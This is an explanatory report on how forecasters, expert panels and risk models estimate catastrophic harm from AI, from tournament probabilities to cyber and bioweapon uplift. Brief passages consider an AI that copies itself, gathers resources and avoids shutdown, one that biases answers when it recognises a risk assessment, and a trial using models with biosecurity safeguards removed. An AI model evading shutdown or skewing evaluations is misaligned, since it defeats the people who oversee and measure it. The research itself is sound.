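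Some of the variation is harder to explain. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates: about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end and 13% at the most expensive. When models reasoned for longer, their best guesses barely changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose. Kauk considers whether newer systems have some information about their own abilities, but the results could also mean that these systems more closely reflect what people have written. Training models on text without published estimates and then asking them the same question could help separate these explanations.

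Kauk's data reliably show the answers the models give when asked this question in English. People who ask it will usually get a figure near 10% and may mistake it for a consensus among experts, who are deeply divided.

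## Do forecasting tournaments and expert panels do better?

People who run forecasting tournaments and expert panels try to fix the main weaknesses of one-round surveys. They ask participants to explain their forecasts, show them other people's reasons and let them revise. Some also pay participants for accuracy. They then combine the forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. This takes months, and it is worthwhile only if the forecasts are better than a survey's.

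### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into points. The forecasting website Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, based on ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If the forecaster reports a probability of q, the expected score is

0.7 × ln q + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

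Some forecasts are scored by the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives the highest expected score, −0.61, compared with −0.76 for an exaggerated 90% and −0.69 for a cautious 50%. Statisticians call such a rule proper because forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

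The logarithmic scoring rule works well for questions that resolve within months, but it is nearly useless for extinction by 2100. Extinction would leave nobody to pay, and if humanity survives, a forecaster who gave a probability of 0.38% scores −0.004 and one who gave 3% scores −0.030. Few people would work hard for that difference, especially if they had to wait 75 years for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which has run most of the large exercises on AI risk, uses a method called reciprocal scoring to avoid waiting for outcomes. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the Institute to write up the AI results of its 2022 tournament, explains that forecasters gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers could score this second set of predictions as soon as the tournament ended. The hope is that forecasters who expect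 the others to be careful and well informed will predict their answers by trying to work out the right one.

A weakness of this measure is that it rewards forecasters for predicting the group's answer even when they think that answer is wrong. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well on it are also more accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts about 2100.

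### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments before settling on their answers. Prizes went to good forecasters and to people who wrote persuasive explanations.

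A catastrophe, in this tournament, meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
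| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups also disagreed about the total danger from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is in general.

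Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The ratios of their median estimates imply that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. People on remote islands might survive a nuclear war, but a hostile AI could seek them out. Some teams doubted this, arguing that an AI would gain little from using resources to kill people in very remote places. Others replied that people would give AI control of critical systems because it ran them more efficiently, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

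The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' answers, were less worried than the rest. Among AI experts in the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% instead of 3%, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters as a group also scored better than the experts, though Hadshar notes that this was only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's views rather than from better foresight.

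The groups disagreed about the probability but mostly agreed about priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when dividing a hypothetical $50 billion, starting from a world that spent nothing on prevention, and they did so only in the survey after the tournament.

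### Why nobody changed their mind

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had expected discussion to bring the two sides closer together.

Poor discussion may be part of the explanation. *The Extinction Tournament*, a critique of the XPT, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant saw only a small fraction of the others. He also thought participants should have spent most of their time on a few central disagreements, but the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement,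 recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames.

Who took part also matters, because the experts who stayed to the end may have been unusually worried about AI. Commenters on the same announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

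The two sides may have disagreed about a question that their shared evidence barely addressed. The most and least worried participants gave similar forecasts for the next few years on 45 indicators. Their disagreement also wasn't mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%.

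Hadshar compares that 1% with the 0.225% that the same superforecasters had given for extinction by AI, and concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples their estimate. The comparison is shaky because the follow-up question was about human extinction, without specifying AI as the cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% without assuming AGI, so assuming it may hardly have changed their estimate. Either way, most superforecasters who assumed AGI was coming still thought humanity would very probably survive.

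The Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues (*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, 2025) recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median probability for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's views of the long-term risk.

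One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

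### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The four questions about AI benchmarks went badly for everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

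| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. The four results are not independent, because language models improved on many tasks at once. They are closer to a single surprise, so a ratio of two to four is a fairer measure of the experts' advantage than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four together.

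Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts seem to have expected faster progress than the superforecasters in every kind of new technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

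The typical individual in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The group median probably beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

The most important result for AI risk is that the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate forecasters had been consistently more or less worried than the others, that would have been a reason to side with them. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

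### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, puts new questions to the same people about once a month for three years, whereas a tournament records what people thought in one year. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. It is broader than the group of 30 or so AI experts in the XPT. Computer scientists, economists and industry staff have given surprisingly similar forecasts as groups, though individuals within each group disagree widely.

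In wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as the XPT. They answered for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
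|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Worried and unworried panellists agreed that the risk rises mainly because rapid progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt strict rules first.

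The experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The Institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid world and 30% in the slow one. In the slow world, where the experts put AI risk at 2%, that share implies a total of roughly 7%. Subtracting AI's part leaves about 5% in both worlds, though this is only approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. The experts apparently expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes. Some of them questioned whether anyone could separate the two, because they expected AI to play some part in almost any future catastrophe.

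The slow-world figure for 2100 is close to the 2.13% that XPT superforecasters gave in 2022, and the rapid-world figure is close to the 12% that XPT experts gave. So one group of experts' estimates now vary with the assumed speed of progress by about as much as experts and superforecasters differed four years earlier.

### When progress outruns the forecasts

Since then AI has moved faster than most panellists expected. In the first LEAP waves, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the most sceptical quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI's solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, came in September 2026. That summer, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of such a solution within the year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

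The pattern is similar in software. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the longest tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI systems complete at least 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the survey wave held in April and May, the median expert forecast that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

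The simplest response is to give more weight to the rapid-progress row of the table. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would estimate a 4% risk of catastrophe by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Someone who gave it a 75% chance would estimate 8%. The rapid scenario has not fully happened, since it also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks, but it is much more plausible now than when the panel started.

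This arithmetic moves people between the two rows but keeps the numbers in each row fixed, and panellists might revise those numbers too after living through rapid progress. They could raise them if safety work falls behind, or lower them if powerful systems turn out to be manageable. The fivefold ratio also doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Rapid progress might tend to occur in worlds where countries are already racing each other, and some of the extra danger would then come from the race. Alexander draws the same distinction between a conditional forecast, which describes what tends to go with a condition, and a causal one, which describes what would happen if somebody changed it.

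Superforecasters seem to have responded to the pace of AI progress. Between the first and eighth waves, they raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, and their median date for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. They are also no longer less worried than the experts on every question about harm. In wave 9, they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

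### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP panellists were asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match for reality. This is another form of reciprocal scoring, and it allowed the Institute to reward good answers. In November 2025 the Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, but that figure is a forecast of the panel's choices, not a direct estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

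*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on a discussion forum, objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most will choose "moderate". Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid". Both would answer 23%, although the first expert gives "rapid" no chance of winning the vote.

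One of the LEAP report's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that the method relies on the wisdom of crowds, and offered only to add that the scenarios were "best matching" descriptions. After further argument, the Institute corrected both the report and the announcement in early December 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. That wording is accurate, but the 23% can't be used as the missing weight in the calculation above.

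The post also argued that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, so respondents who expected stagnation had no lower option. The author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI's progress in software since then has weakened the objection as a prediction, but it was a reasonable point about survey design, because the options offered can influence what people regard as normal.

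Good Judgment raised another dispute in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), arguing that the Institute's blog post on wave 5 made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI forecasting than the full report did. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Both episodes are still a reason to look up the exact question before quoting a panel's headline figure.

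### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, compared AI risks with one another instead of estimating a single total. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

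The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They could also explain their choices. In the later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The study included no superforecasters and offered no prizes for accuracy.

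A rubric defined levels of severity for ten kinds of harm. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Experts also gave estimates for a world in which everyone makes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

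| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | Catastrophic harm, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The experts thought ordinary precautions would help, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately described those precautions only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The drops were larger for risks at the top of the table, which may be partly because higher estimates have more room to fall.

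Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their estimates as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the researchers never asked for the combined probability, and the risks are likely to occur together. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The combined chance must be at least 21.5%, the estimate for the largest single risk, but how much higher it is can't be determined from the study.

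The researchers also acknowledge that their experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that some nominated themselves for the study, which could attract the more worried ones. They treat 10% as a convenient threshold for comparing risks, and say that a small change in the rubric could move some risks across it.

### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from a single risk by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave 1% for all AI catastrophes together over the same period, even with rapid progress. The two studies defined catastrophe differently. LEAP's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, which is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths. The Delphi experts could also count financial losses or the collapse of democracy as catastrophic, even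 if nobody died. LEAP asked about politics separately, and its experts gave high probabilities there too. If AI progress is rapid, they saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would be authoritarian by 2040.

The different thresholds cannot explain everything, because LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The financial threshold is the same as in the Delphi study and the threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower, so this figure ought to be higher than the Delphi figures, but it is lower than the one for dangerous capabilities alone.

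One likely reason is that LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi experts may have counted harm that builds up over five years. For example, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and LEAP's experts expect that figure to reach $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. On that path, losses from 2026 to 2030 would total about $170 billion in FBI reports alone. AI would be responsible for only part of this, but an expert who added up losses over the five years could easily reach $100 billion without any single disaster. The high ranking of environmental harm and unemployment, which do their damage gradually, suggests that many experts counted this way.

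Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report means while LEAP reports medians, and in Grace's survey the means were two to three times the medians. The Delphi experts also rated risks in their own specialities, which they may take more seriously than other people do. The answer format could have contributed too. Someone with little idea how bad a risk is might spread 100 points fairly evenly over five levels, which puts about 20% on catastrophe. An equally unsure LEAP panellist, answering a single question about the death of a tenth of humanity, would more naturally write a small number.

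Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, and attribute the larger gap with the tournaments to the difference in thresholds. That explanation looks incomplete given LEAP's question about the smaller event. The Delphi study's ranking of risks is more useful than its absolute estimates, because experts used the same rubric and format for every risk.

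### AI systems as forecasters

Panels like these are slow and expensive, and AI systems may soon do much of the routine work. Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team made up of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how the contest works. Both teams answer the same questions, which resolve within a few months, and the professionals' forecasts stay hidden so that the bots cannot copy them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members'. If p is the probability a team gave to the outcome that occurred, the bots' score is

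100 × ln(p of the bots / p of the professionals)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, the score they would get by giving 49% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 60%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, which corresponds to 59.8% against 60%. Neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from a tie. The best individual forecasters are still human, and professionals took the top four places in the summer. Choosing the bots carefully also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.

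Other contests have produced similar results. In August 2026, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark, although the human forecasts date from 2024.

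The questions in these contests are about things like Tesla's deliveries or the price of petrol, which have recent data and are settled quickly. Questions about catastrophic risk are different, and LEAP's are also conditional. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year before November 2026. The Institute's experts expect gradual improvement and are building a new test. For causal questions, they are experimenting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

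Humans and machines are both still poor at forecasting AI. Alexander observes that the best of both have underestimated its progress every year. A bot that matches professionals at predicting petrol prices could therefore still be badly wrong about how soon the rapid-progress world will arrive, and estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on that timing.

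## How are tests of AI systems turned into estimates of harm?

Panels such as LEAP estimate the danger from AI in general. A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs a narrower estimate, and its evidence is mostly test scores. Suppose its model solves 55% of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Nobody can tell from that score how much more damage criminals would do with the model's help.

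The damage also depends on how many criminals there are, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than as estimates of risk. Most AI companies' safety rules don't include a risk model. If a new system reaches a set level of ability, the company adds safeguards, but it cannot calculate how much they reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

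Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the companies' thresholds for hacking in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found further faults. Many thresholds use undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and some don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Companies also tend to compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with people working without AI. If each model raised expected damage by 10% over the previous one, a company could approve ten in a row as minor changes and end up with 2.6 times the original expected damage. A few thresholds contain numbers. For example, the AI company Magic set one at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks.

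### Six steps from a test score to yearly damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proposed a way to get from scores to harm. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one benchmark to one probability. The new method covers a whole attack, using the formula

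expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Standard lists give about 560 combinations for hacking, so the analyst keeps those that are realistic, have been common and might become easier with AI. An invented example is a scenario in which criminal gangs lock small companies' files and demand a ransom.

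Next, the analyst breaks the scenario into steps small enough for experts to judge. For example, a gang might succeed only if it gets into a company's network, spreads through it and locks the files before anyone intervenes. Smaller steps are easier to match to particular tests. But they also leave more room for experts to imagine different versions of the attack, and estimates for different versions may not be consistent with each other.

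The third step is to estimate a baseline, the harm that attackers would do without AI. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year. If the chances of passing the three stages are 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the attempt has passed the earlier stages, then 10% of attempts succeed. At $200,000 per success, the expected damage is $40 million a year. In real models, these figures come from past incidents and industry data, and a specialist reviews them. To test whether one such reviewer would catch errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

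The analyst then chooses tests that bear on each factor. The best evidence would come from uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI to measure uplift, the increase in an attacker's success or scale due to AI assistance. Such studies are expensive and go out of date with each new model, so Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks. They look for tasks that resemble the attack and can be ranked by difficulty, including some that the best models can't yet solve.

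No data directly connect benchmark tasks to real attacks, so in the fifth step experts estimate the connection. They judge what value each factor would have if a given task were the hardest that an AI could reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They answer in a two-round form of Delphi study, each giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, one scenario requires 50 such answers from every expert.

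Suppose that the gangs get an AI of a certain ability and the experts' best guesses are as follows.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 22% |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 28% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1 | 0% |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $90 million | 2.25 | 100% |

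No single factor rises by more than 50%, but together they more than double the damage. The last column uses logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the increase. The chance of success accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 2.25, or 50%. A defender could conclude that making attacks fail more often deserves the most attention.

The final step accounts for the experts' uncertainty. The analyst turns each expert's range into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the ends of the curve. If the curve runs from 100 to 200 gangs and 120 is most likely, the mean is 130. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values to get one figure for yearly damage, and repeats this many times. If 90% of the results are above $60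 million, the analyst can be 90% confident that the expected damage is above $60 million, provided the model is right.

Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, because an expert who thinks AI will help with one factor often thinks it will help with the others. If one expert expects no change and another expects all four factors to double, damage either stays the same or rises sixteenfold, for an average of 8.5 times the baseline. Mixing the two experts' answers factor by factor would give an average of about 5 times the baseline (1.5⁴).

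### Nine models of cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to spying by the most capable states. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench; the latter consists of 40 real software flaws. They estimated yearly losses without AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with an AI that could do every task on both benchmarks. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and the best system on BountyBench solved 12.5%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the estimate for an AI that could do every task may now be the more relevant one.

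AI at the 2025 level raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and losses were generally higher still at the top level. In some scenarios this was mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others mainly because it made attacks more successful or more damaging. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. Murray and colleagues found little sign that AI would let ransomware criminals move on to bigger victims, as the growth was mostly in attacks on small companies. The evidence was mixed for power plants and other infrastructure, where AI increased the number of attackers more at large sites, but successful attacks rose more at small ones.

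In the two remaining scenarios, state spying and ransomware against large companies, expected losses were lower with 2025-level AI than without it. This is partly because the estimators thought AI would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest is a side effect of the method, in which a narrower range around the same best guess can lower the mean. Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $1 million, on a curve from $0.4 million to $10 million with a mean of $2.4 million. If an estimator keeps the same best guess for attacks with AI but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million, which cuts the expected loss by more than half.

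All nine models assume that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues defend them by arguing that determined attackers can still get around most safeguards and usually adopt new tools faster than defenders do. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and have more confidence in comparisons, such as which scenario or which stage of an attack is most affected by AI.

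### Simulated experts

Most of those estimates came from a language model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

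The team also gave the small-company scenario to the simulated experts to compare their estimates with the humans'. On probabilities, the simulated experts were within 6% of the humans on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates together makes such gaps much larger. If three quantities were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

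Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the question specified that it could solve all the easier ones too. But one human expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently by overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model with different instructions.

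Using AI to estimate the danger from AI is also circular. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their paper on a workshop with 22 specialists. A system that could recognise a risk assessment might bias its answers, and this would be hard to detect where there are few real outcomes to check against. The researchers don't rule out using AI to simulate experts, since human experts are scarce, but they want human oversight and much more testing.

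### Biological risk

Experts can also skip the chain of steps and judge directly how a test result would change the chance of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises such judgements from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. These were the experts' medians:

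| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were of two kinds. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and make the models hard to trick, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Based on these figures, the two together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

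These are probabilities of passing a threshold, so they don't show how many people would die. Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates expected deaths if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1%, and expected deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the assumed severity.

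Most participants in the Institute's study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' estimate should have risen to 1.5% at that point. But that increase depends on whether an AI that answers virology questions well can also help people do laboratory work.

The nonprofit Active Site tested this belief in a randomised trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict how many people would complete all three core tasks.

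| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pools results from several tasks and estimates that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. People with language models probably also got further through the intermediate steps.

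The forecasters had expected a larger effect, but the results barely changed their estimate of the wider danger. Their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would be 0.7% if a later trial with newer models found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. So they thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the original risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

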